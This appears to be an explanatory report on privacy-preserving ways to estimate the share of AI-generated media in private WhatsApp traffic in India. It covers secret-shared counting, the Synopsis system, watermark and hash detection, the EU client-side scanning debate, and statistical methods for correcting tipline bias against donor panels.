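Phones can send exact answers without revealing them if they split each one between two servers run by different organisations. For a "yes", which counts as 1, a phone might send 384,112 to one server and 615,889 to the other. The servers count like an odometer that returns to zero at 1,000,000, so the two numbers add up to 1. Each server adds up what it received from all the phones, and adding the two totals in the same way gives the number of yeses. Neither server learns anything about a single phone's answer from its own numbers.

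The servers then add noise to the total before publishing it. The usual standard for how much noise they need is differential privacy, which requires that a change in one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. Randomised response meets this standard with ε = 1, since 73% ÷ 27% is about e. For a count, noise from the Laplace distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, is enough. At the same ε, it would typically change the number of yeses among 10,000 phones by about 1.4, compared with about 96 under randomised response.

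The improvement requires users to trust that the two organisations won't pool their numbers, whereas with randomised response they need to trust only the software on their own phones. A phone running tampered software could also submit 1,000 instead of 1, so the system needs a way to check that each hidden number is valid.

### How Synopsis works

Synopsis, a system Xiao and colleagues built for journalists, applies these techniques to donated text messages. The messages do leave the phone, but in fragments that no server can read.

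The donor's software turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and shortens the list while nearly preserving the distances between messages. Software can often reconstruct the exact text from an embedding, so the donor's software splits it into shares and sends one to each of several servers. It also makes a second copy, adds random noise to the numbers and splits that copy too. Nobody can reassemble a message as long as at least one server remains uncompromised.

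A journalist then writes an example of the message she is looking for. The servers count how many of a day's donated messages lie within a chosen distance of it, working on the shares throughout, and release only the result. She can query the messages in four ways.

| Query | Copy searched | Result | Privacy budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine count | Exact embeddings | Number of matches, plus noise | Every time |
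| Fine threshold | Exact embeddings | Whether matches pass a threshold | Only if they do |
| Coarse count | Noisy embeddings | Number of matches | None |
| Coarse threshold | Noisy embeddings | Whether matches pass a threshold | None |

The budget limits the total ε of the fine queries about one day's messages. Without a limit, a journalist could repeat a query until the noise averaged out. When a day's budget runs out, the servers delete the exact embeddings for that day and keep only the noisy ones. Coarse queries don't use the budget because the noise is already in the stored data.

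Xiao and colleagues tested Synopsis on 34,024 Hindi messages from 12 public WhatsApp groups, using a query about the Ayodhya temple. Coarse counts showed peaks in the middle and at the end of January 2024, and fine-grained counts then correctly identified 22 January, the day of the inauguration. Queries took about 30 seconds, and fine-grained queries were more than 94% accurate on benchmark tasks. Query time grows in proportion to the number of messages, so a query over 5.5 million messages, the size of Nemani and Garimella's panel, would take roughly an hour and a half on the same machine.

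The coarse queries tend to overestimate. A smaller set of 3,442 messages from 26 days had about three true matches a day. At ε = 1, the fine counts were off by 0.6 messages on average and the coarse ones by 39. Coarse threshold queries wrongly signalled a surge on 7 of 24 days, while fine ones did so on none of 23. As with rare AI-generated items, noise moves some matching messages out of range and some non-matching ones into it, so the count rises when non-matching messages are far more numerous. The count also cannot fall below zero, so on a day without matches any error raises it.

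Synopsis protects individual messages rather than people, so its guarantee is weaker for someone with many matching messages. For a person with 50, ε can be up to 50 times as large. Xiao and colleagues chose this because a few very active accounts send much of the material journalists investigate, and hiding everything such an account sent would take so much noise that the results would be useless.

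### What Synopsis would need to count AI-generated media

Synopsis compares the meaning of texts, so its queries cannot identify AI-generated pictures. The donor's software would have to run a detector on each item and attach the result as a hidden 1 or 0, which the servers could add up as they now add up matches. The servers would also need the total number of media items to calculate the AI-generated share. If 100 donors in the network received 10,000 deliveries, of which 200 were AI-generated, noise of about 1.4 would be negligible compared with the sampling error.

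Counting distinct items would be much slower, because the servers would have to find copies by comparing hidden perceptual hashes. Checking every pair among 10,000 deliveries would take about 50 million comparisons, or 14 hours at Synopsis's present speed of about a millisecond per comparison.

Checking the labels would be a bigger problem, since experts cannot examine a random sample of media that nobody can read. Researchers would need a second group of donors who let experts see their media, and would have to assume that the detector makes mistakes equally often in both groups. They would also have to trust the donors' software, because WhatsApp's encryption deliberately prevents recipients from proving that they received a particular message. A donor with a modified app could therefore invent messages.

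### Matching pictures against a list of known fakes

A phone can recognize known fakes without a detector if it has a list of them. Kazemi and colleagues describe a 2020 proposal by Reis, Melo, Garimella and Benevenuto for phones to compare incoming images with the perceptual hashes of images that fact-checkers had already debunked, and to alert the user to a match. Kazemi and colleagues suggested filling the list from tiplines, which they estimated could help identify up to 40% of misinformation shares in public groups.

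The same software could count matches with known AI-generated images instead of displaying alerts. Slow fact-checking would then matter much less. An alert is useful only if it arrives before the user forwards the picture, but the phone could count matches among a month's stored pictures after fact-checkers had finished the list.

The result would be a lower bound on the AI-generated share, because the list contains only fakes that somebody noticed. As in capture-recapture, comparing more pairs also produces more false matches. Comparing a user's 100 items with 5,000 hashes makes 500,000 pairs, so a false-match rate of one in 10 million pairs would give about 5% of users a false match. Anyone who makes fakes can also install the app and alter a picture until it no longer matches.

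### A watermark detector on the phone

A watermark detector on the phone would also catch watermarked items that nobody had reported, but it could help people remove or forge the watermark. In the simple scheme described earlier, which adds a faint pattern to the pixels, the detector needs the same secret key as the software that adds the mark. Anyone who extracted the key from the app could subtract the pattern from a fake or add it to a genuine photograph.

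Locking the detector inside protected hardware would hide the key, but an attacker could still submit slightly altered copies of a picture, keeping the changes that lowered the score, until the detector no longer recognised the mark. Showing only "yes" or "no" instead of a score would slow this down. Randomised response would not help if the attacker could read the detector's answer on his own phone before the software added noise.

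A company could keep the detector on its own server and compute the result jointly with the phone under encryption, without seeing the picture. It would still have to limit how many checks each phone could make. Secrecy matters less for a detector of an openly published watermark such as Pixel Seal, but that detector would find only the output of tools that use the watermark.

### Whether checking on the phone breaks the promise of encryption

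Client-side scanning means checking messages on the phone, before encryption or after decryption, and reporting the result to someone else. The dispute over it is mostly about its use to find images of child sexual abuse and identify the people who send them.

Abelson, Anderson and other security researchers made the best-known case against client-side scanning in a 2021 paper, *Bugs in Our Pockets*. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. People rely on encryption to keep outsiders from learning what a conversation contains, and a scanner can defeat that purpose without touching the keys. It also examines everyone, including people nobody suspects of anything. Users cannot confirm what it looks for, because the hash of a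 protest poster looks much like the hash of an abuse image. A government could also demand that a company add hashes to the list.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights organisation, made a similar argument in 2021, when Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

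Even a system that releases only counts reveals information that encryption would hide. Xiao and colleagues show this for Synopsis with a hypothetical attacker who makes a user send 1,000 copies of one of two messages, then checks which count rises. Even if the user sends only one copy and the system adds noise at ε = 1, the attacker could guess which message was sent up to 73% of the time, compared with practically no better than 50% under encryption alone.

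Advocates of scanning argue that if a service cannot check messages at all, images of child abuse can circulate on it without anyone finding the victims. They also argue that matching against a list reveals nothing about a picture that isn't on it, because nobody can turn a hash back into an image and only a match leads to a report. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organisation, wrote in November 2025 that the technology for matching known images was effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which lets companies scan unencrypted messages, credits voluntary scanning with helping to identify and rescue victims. But its preamble concedes that scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, which includes those whose messages match nothing.

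A counting app that volunteers install is much easier to defend, because it runs with the recipient's consent. If the app releases only totals, nobody can use it to report a person for a message. The senders have not consented, as with donated messages, but Xiao and colleagues compare the donor to a journalist's source who passes on what others told her.

Even if users consent to a counter, a later update could turn it into a reporting tool. The risk is lower if the counter is a separate app with published code that users can delete, rather than part of WhatsApp. Xiao and colleagues warn against using their design in a system that involves the messaging company, because the company's incentives are different.

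Relying on volunteers brings back selection bias. If 5% of users install the counter and 45% of them have received AI-generated media, compared with 35% of everyone else, the estimate will be 9.5 percentage points too high. That is more than four times the margin from randomised response with 10,000 phones. WhatsApp could remove the bias by putting the counter on every phone, but then users would not have chosen it, and most of the critics' objections would apply even if the company published only totals.

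### EU proposals on scanning private messages

The EU is negotiating a regulation against child sexual abuse that its opponents call "Chat Control". It could determine whether messaging companies may check private messages on phones, though it does not concern AI-generated media. The European Commission's 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted messages. Governments disagreed for years, with Denmark among those pushing for mandatory scanning and Poland, Czechia and the Netherlands among those resisting it, according to EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026). *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) reports that the Council, which represents the governments, reached a position on 26 November 2025.

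A separate temporary law had let companies scan messages voluntarily since 2021. It expired on 3 April 2026 because the Parliament and the Council could not agree in time to extend it. In July they adopted a replacement that is valid until 3 April 2028, and the Parliament's amendments excluded end-to-end encrypted services, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. WhatsApp and Signal are therefore exempt (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). The law covers only scanning to combat child sexual abuse, so Meta could not rely on it to count AI-generated media even in unencrypted chats.

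According to the anoni.net community, the three institutions had provisionally agreed by June to leave encrypted content out of the permanent regulation. The remaining dispute was about other messages. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Parliament wanted companies to search only the messages of specific users, with a judge's permission, and that the Council and Commission disagreed.

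A document leaked on 1 December put the exclusion of encrypted messages in doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. *The EU is sneaking mass surveillance through the backdoor*, an opinion piece by Fazi (2026), describes a leaked draft that still excludes encrypted messages but does not rule out checking them on the device before encryption. If Fazi is right, the exclusion would do little to stop client-side scanning.

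Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against the plans, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). Member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, though Reuter considered an agreement by then far from certain. Without an agreement, the temporary law and its exemption for encrypted services will remain in force until April 2028.

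## Combining the sources into one estimate

A tipline can supply figures every week for years, but those figures depend on what people choose to report. A volunteer panel also includes messages that nobody doubted, but recruiting one is slow and expensive. Researchers can use a panel to measure how inflated the tipline figures are, then use the tipline to track changes until the next panel.

Simply pooling the messages would let the larger collection dominate the estimate, even though the smaller one is better. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with official records. The larger survey typically had about 25,000 respondents, and its estimates were off by 37% on average. The smaller one had a designed sample of about 2,700, and its estimates were off by 14%.

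### Anchoring a tipline to a panel

Suppose a panel finds that 2% of media deliveries are AI-generated in a month when AI-generated items make up 20% of a tipline's messages. The reporting ratio r is the odds of 20% divided by the odds of 2%:

r = (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 12

Six months later, the tipline share is 33%. If r is still 12, prevalence has risen to 3.9%. If news about deepfakes has doubled r, as in the earlier example, prevalence is still 2%. Researchers have to renew the anchor with another panel to find out which is true.

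The new panel can be small, because it only has to tell 2% from 3.9%. That takes about 530 independent items, or about 2,500 with a design effect of 4.8, if the researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real rise. (This treats the first panel's 2% as exact.)

Any error in the first panel carries over to every later estimate. If that panel contained 10,000 items with the same design effect, its 95% interval would run from 1.4% to 2.6%, so r could be anywhere from about 9 to 18. A tipline share of 33% would then mean a prevalence between 2.7% and 5.0%, even if r had not changed, and more tips would not narrow this range. For the same reason, labelling errors matter more in the panel than in the tipline. If tipline staff always miss the same share of fakes, r largely corrects for this, but if the panel's checkers miss half of the fakes, every later estimate is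 about half the true value.

Statisticians have used this approach for COVID-19 in England. Most tests went to people with symptoms or a known contact, so the share of positive tests was far above the infection rate. *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* (Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this bias using REACT, a survey of random samples from the health service's patient register. Its bias parameter is the natural logarithm of the ratio of infected people's odds of being tested to everyone else's. A value of 3 means infected people's odds were about 20 times higher.

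The team estimated the parameter for each of nine regions, let it change smoothly over time, and applied it to test counts from smaller local areas. In three survey rounds, the corrected local figures differed from REACT's by no more than 0.08 percentage points on average, and they had narrower margins of error because they drew on far more tests. When the team left out one survey round, the estimates for that period became less precise, but the average error was 0.05 points.

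Researchers could likewise estimate r for a whole state and apply it to a tipline's figures for each district. However, the six Indian tiplines that Shahi and Hale studied seemed to have separate audiences, so each tipline would need its own ratio.

### How household surveys corrected HIV estimates

HIV researchers have combined a biased data stream with a careful sample for much longer. From the mid-1980s, health authorities tracked the epidemic by testing blood from pregnant women at antenatal clinics. After 2000, many countries also tested people in random samples of households. *Comparison of adult HIV prevalence from national population-based surveys* (Gouws, Mishra and Fowler, 2008) compared the two in 26 countries and found that clinic data overstated prevalence by about 20%. The UN HIV programme's *AIDS epidemic update* (UNAIDS, 2007) describes a rule of multiplying the clinic figure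 by 0.8 in countries with widespread epidemics but no household survey.

This average correction could be badly wrong for a single country. In the rural Central African Republic, it would have turned a clinic figure of 15.4% into 12.3%, while the household survey figure was 4.7%. In urban Chad, the survey figure was higher than the clinic figure. A reporting ratio taken from another country's tipline could be just as misleading.

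India had the most dramatic revision. UNAIDS had estimated that 5.7 million people there were living with HIV in 2005, with a range of 3.4 to 9.4 million. Dandona, Lakshmi and colleagues (2006), in *Is the HIV burden in India being overestimated?*, explained why such figures were too high. In one southern district, the official method gave two to three times as many infections as a population survey, mainly because officials added a separate estimate from clinics for sexually transmitted infections. Private doctors also sent patients they knew or suspected to be HIV-positive to the public hospitals that supplied the data, much as users forward suspicious videos to a tipline.

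A national household survey in 2005–2006 then tested more than 100,000 people for HIV. According to UNAIDS's *Q + A on India's revised AIDS estimates*, experts used the survey to set the level of HIV prevalence in each state. They added estimates for high-risk groups that the survey may have missed, and took the trend from clinics with consistent data for 2001 to 2006. UNAIDS's *2.5 million people living with HIV in India* (2007) gives the result as 2.5 million people with HIV and an adult prevalence of about 0.36%.

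The new figure was below the entire earlier range, which evidently did not allow for the size of the error in the method itself. The drop did not mean that infections had halved. UNAIDS warned readers not to compare the new estimates with those published before, and recalculated earlier years by the new method. The first anchored estimate of AI-generated media could cause the same confusion if it is far below the familiar tipline figures.

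### What carries over from HIV to messaging

Researchers can also use a careful sample to estimate how common AI-generated media is, and a regular stream of data to track how that changes. They can add separate estimates for groups the sample misses, such as closed party groups.

Their anchor would be much weaker. Most of the household surveys that Gouws and colleagues used had response rates above 70%, but no more than 15% of people donated in the Indian trial of random recruitment. In the earlier example with that donation rate, the panel's estimate of the AI-generated share was 3% when the true share was about 2.15%. Every later estimate anchored to it would be about 40% too high, but the trend would still be about right.

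AI-generated media can also change much faster than HIV prevalence. Household surveys are so expensive that countries can usually run them only once every five years, according to UNAIDS's *The process behind India's revised AIDS estimates*. That gap is tolerable for HIV because people live with the virus for years, but BOOM's AI-generated share more than doubled in one year. People and software may also miss more fakes as generators improve, whereas HIV blood tests do not become less accurate as the virus spreads.

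Johnson, Kubjane and Eaton (2020), in *Challenges in estimating HIV prevalence trends and geographical variation in HIV prevalence*, simulated South Africa's epidemic and found that the bias in antenatal clinic data changed over time, and differently at different ages. Two sources can also match closely by accident. *Comparison of programmatic data from antenatal clinics with population-based HIV prevalence estimates* reports a prevalence of 18.0% at clinics in western Kenya and 18.4% among women in the general population. The clinic patients were younger, which lowered their figure, but HIV was more common among them at every age, which raised it by almost the same amount.

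### Giving each source its own bias term

Formal evidence synthesis can combine any number of sources, giving each a bias term with a stated range for how large the bias might be. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, applied this method to eight studies of a treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. Assessors used a checklist of possible flaws to examine each study and marked a range for the effect of each one. Allowing for these biases changed the combined result by about 10% and almost tripled its variance.

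After correcting each source for its expected bias, the analyst takes a weighted average, with

weight = 1 ÷ (sampling variance + bias variance)

When prevalence is low, this is easiest to do with logarithms, so that each uncertainty is a factor. In the invented example below, a factor of 2 means the analyst is 95% sure the true prevalence is between half and twice the estimate.

| Source | Corrected estimate | Uncertainty factor | Share of total weight |
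|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 2% | 1.5 | 68% |
| Watermark count | 1.5% | 2 | 23% |
| Tipline | 4% | 3 | 9% |

The combined estimate is 2.0%, with a range of 1.4% to 2.8%. The tipline gets little weight no matter how many messages it receives, because more messages reduce only its sampling variance.

The combined range is narrower than the panel's own, which is justified only if the sources' biases are independent. They may well not be, because if the watermark count comes from the same panel, people's refusal to donate data distorts both figures in the same direction.

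*A Bayesian hierarchical modeling approach to combining multiple data sources* (2020), which estimates numbers of people who inject drugs, assumes that each method's bias is the same every year. A tipline's bias would change whenever deepfakes were in the news. The model also assumes that the biases of its two methods are equal and opposite, to avoid favouring either. If a panel estimated 2% and a tipline 20%, the combined estimate would be about 7%, which is hard to defend when the tipline is known to overestimate.

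Sources can also contribute to different parts of the estimate. *A Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Approach to Estimate Disease Prevalence in Hard-To-Reach Populations* (2018), a study of hepatitis C in New York, makes this point about drug treatment clinics. Clinic data can show how common the disease is among New Yorkers who inject drugs, but not how many inject drugs. Similarly, sentinels in party groups can be used to estimate the AI-generated share within those groups, but not how much of all traffic passes through them.

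Most of these models are Bayesian, meaning that they start from a prior, which states which values are plausible before seeing the data. *Estimation of HIV Burden through Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2014) describes this as an advantage, because the prior can include experts' knowledge of the biases. But *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) found that estimates with a vague prior tended to be too high when the outcome was rare and the sample small. For example, if 3 of 300 items are AI-generated, the observed share is 1%, but a prior that treats every prevalence from 0% to 100% as equally likely raises the estimate to 1.3%.

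### Reporting bounds instead

Researchers can combine the sources without weights by finding the lowest and highest prevalence consistent with each source and taking the overlap. In the earlier watermark example, prevalence among donors was about 1.0% to 2.2%. Suppose that 15% of people donate and that the AI-generated share among refusers is between half and twice the share among donors. The range for everyone is then 0.5% to 4.1%. If a tipline's share is 20% and r is between 5 and 30, the tipline range is 0.8% to 4.8%. If both sets of assumptions hold, prevalence is between 0.8% and 4.1%.

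A reader who disagrees with an assumption can replace it. For example, if r could be 50, the bottom of the range would fall to 0.5%. If the two ranges had not overlapped, at least one assumption would have been wrong.

Bounds are the better choice for now because nobody has measured r or coverage in private chats. An expert's range for either would be mostly guesswork, and a weighted average would make that guesswork look more precise than it is. Formal synthesis will be more useful after several panels have shown how much r varies.

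### Why 1% and 20.5% can both be right

The most prominent figures for India differ about twentyfold. Garimella and Chauchard found that about 1% of viral items in their 2023 panel were AI-generated, while 20.5% of BOOM's fact-checks in 2025 concerned AI-generated content. Garimella concluded from the panel that AI-generated content had much less volume and reach than other misleading or hateful viral content, but someone who saw only BOOM's figure might conclude the opposite.

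The figures are about two years apart and measure different things. The panel's 1% is a share of viral pictures and videos that donors received on WhatsApp. BOOM's 20.5% is a share of the items it chose to debunk, some of which came from open social media.

The odds formula shows how much of the gap selection would have to explain.

| AI-generated share of viral items in 2025 | How many times likelier an AI-generated item was to become a BOOM fact-check |
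|---|---|
| 1% | 26 |
| 3% | 8 |
| 10% | 2.3 |
| 20.5% | 1 |

Every row fits both published figures. A ratio of 26 would require users to be about 13 times as likely to report AI-generated items as other items, and editors to be twice as likely to choose them, which is high but possible. A panel from 2025 would have shown which row is most accurate.

### What an adequate study would need

To measure a prevalence of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, a study needs

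1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 9,500 independent items

With a design effect of 4.8, which is for 20 items per group, that becomes about 46,000. Taking fewer items from more groups would reduce the design effect. Donors gave an average of 2.5 groups each in the first Indian pilot and 1.7 in the panel of Liu and colleagues, and these averages produce the ranges below.

| Items per group | Items to label | Groups | Donors | People to approach if 15% donate |
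|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46,000 | 2,300 | 900 to 1,350 | 6,000 to 9,000 |
| 5 | 17,000 | 3,400 | 1,400 to 2,000 | 9,000 to 13,000 |

The second design needs far less labelling but about 50% more donors. Either is feasible, since Liu and colleagues recruited 3,500 donors, although they used quotas. The correlation within groups is unknown, and neighbours may donate the same groups, so the first round should measure the design effect. The margin of 0.2 points covers only sampling error, and the bias from refusals could easily be larger.

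A study of viral messages alone would be harder. Donors in Liu and colleagues' panel supplied about 21 frequently forwarded messages each, so collecting 46,000 would take about 2,200 donors. In two smaller panels described by Garimella and colleagues, 75 participants supplied 610 viral messages and 74 supplied 177. The study would need about 5,600 donors at the first panel's rate and 19,000 at the second's.

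Experts could check only the items a classifier flags and a random sample of the rest. If 1% of the 46,000 items are AI-generated, the earlier classifier, with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, would flag about 1,700 items, of which about 370 would be AI-generated. Experts could check all 1,700 and a random 5,000 of the unflagged items, where they would find about ten more. This would widen the margin of error from 0.2 to about 0.23 percentage points.

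The researchers should also run every available watermark detector on the roughly 380 confirmed AI-generated items. This would measure the combined effect of coverage and survival to within about five percentage points, or somewhat more if the items are clustered. Running the detectors on the 5,000 unflagged items could reveal fakes that the experts missed. The researchers must run all of these checks before the software blurs faces, and donors must agree to any upload to a company's detector.

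Labellers should record wholly synthetic, partly synthetic and AI-edited items separately, so that others can apply a different definition of AI-generated media. The mix of media varies by country. *WhatsApp Explorer* found that images made up close to 40% of messages in India, while Brazilians sent a larger share of audio and video. A Brazilian study would therefore need more checks for AI-generated voices.

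WhatsApp Explorer can cover four months around each visit, so a round every four months would leave no gap. One full round a year and two small ones of about 2,500 items each would be a reasonable plan. A small round needs only 50 to 75 donors at 20 items per group. With so few donors, one unusual group could distort the result, so a surprising result should prompt a full round.

### Whether platforms could supply the missing data

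Laws on access to platform data offer little help with private chats. *Unequal Data Access Regimes in Social Media* (Santini, Leal and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of how transparent 15 platforms are about public posts and advertising in Brazil, the UK and the EU. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to platform data. Brazil has no comprehensive equivalent and consistently scored lowest overall. Access to public posts has also narrowed. In 2024 Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to study Facebook and Instagram, with a more restricted library.

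No such law can make WhatsApp hand over messages it cannot read. But the company evidently has some count of frequently forwarded messages, and it could publish monthly totals by country. These would show how much of the traffic is viral, which researchers now have to estimate from donors' groups.

Fact-checkers could also publish how many of the items sent to their tiplines each month were AI-generated, including items they chose not to investigate. India already has panels, tiplines and the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's experts, so researchers there could estimate a reporting ratio using one month of data from a panel and a tipline that applied the same definition of AI-generated media.
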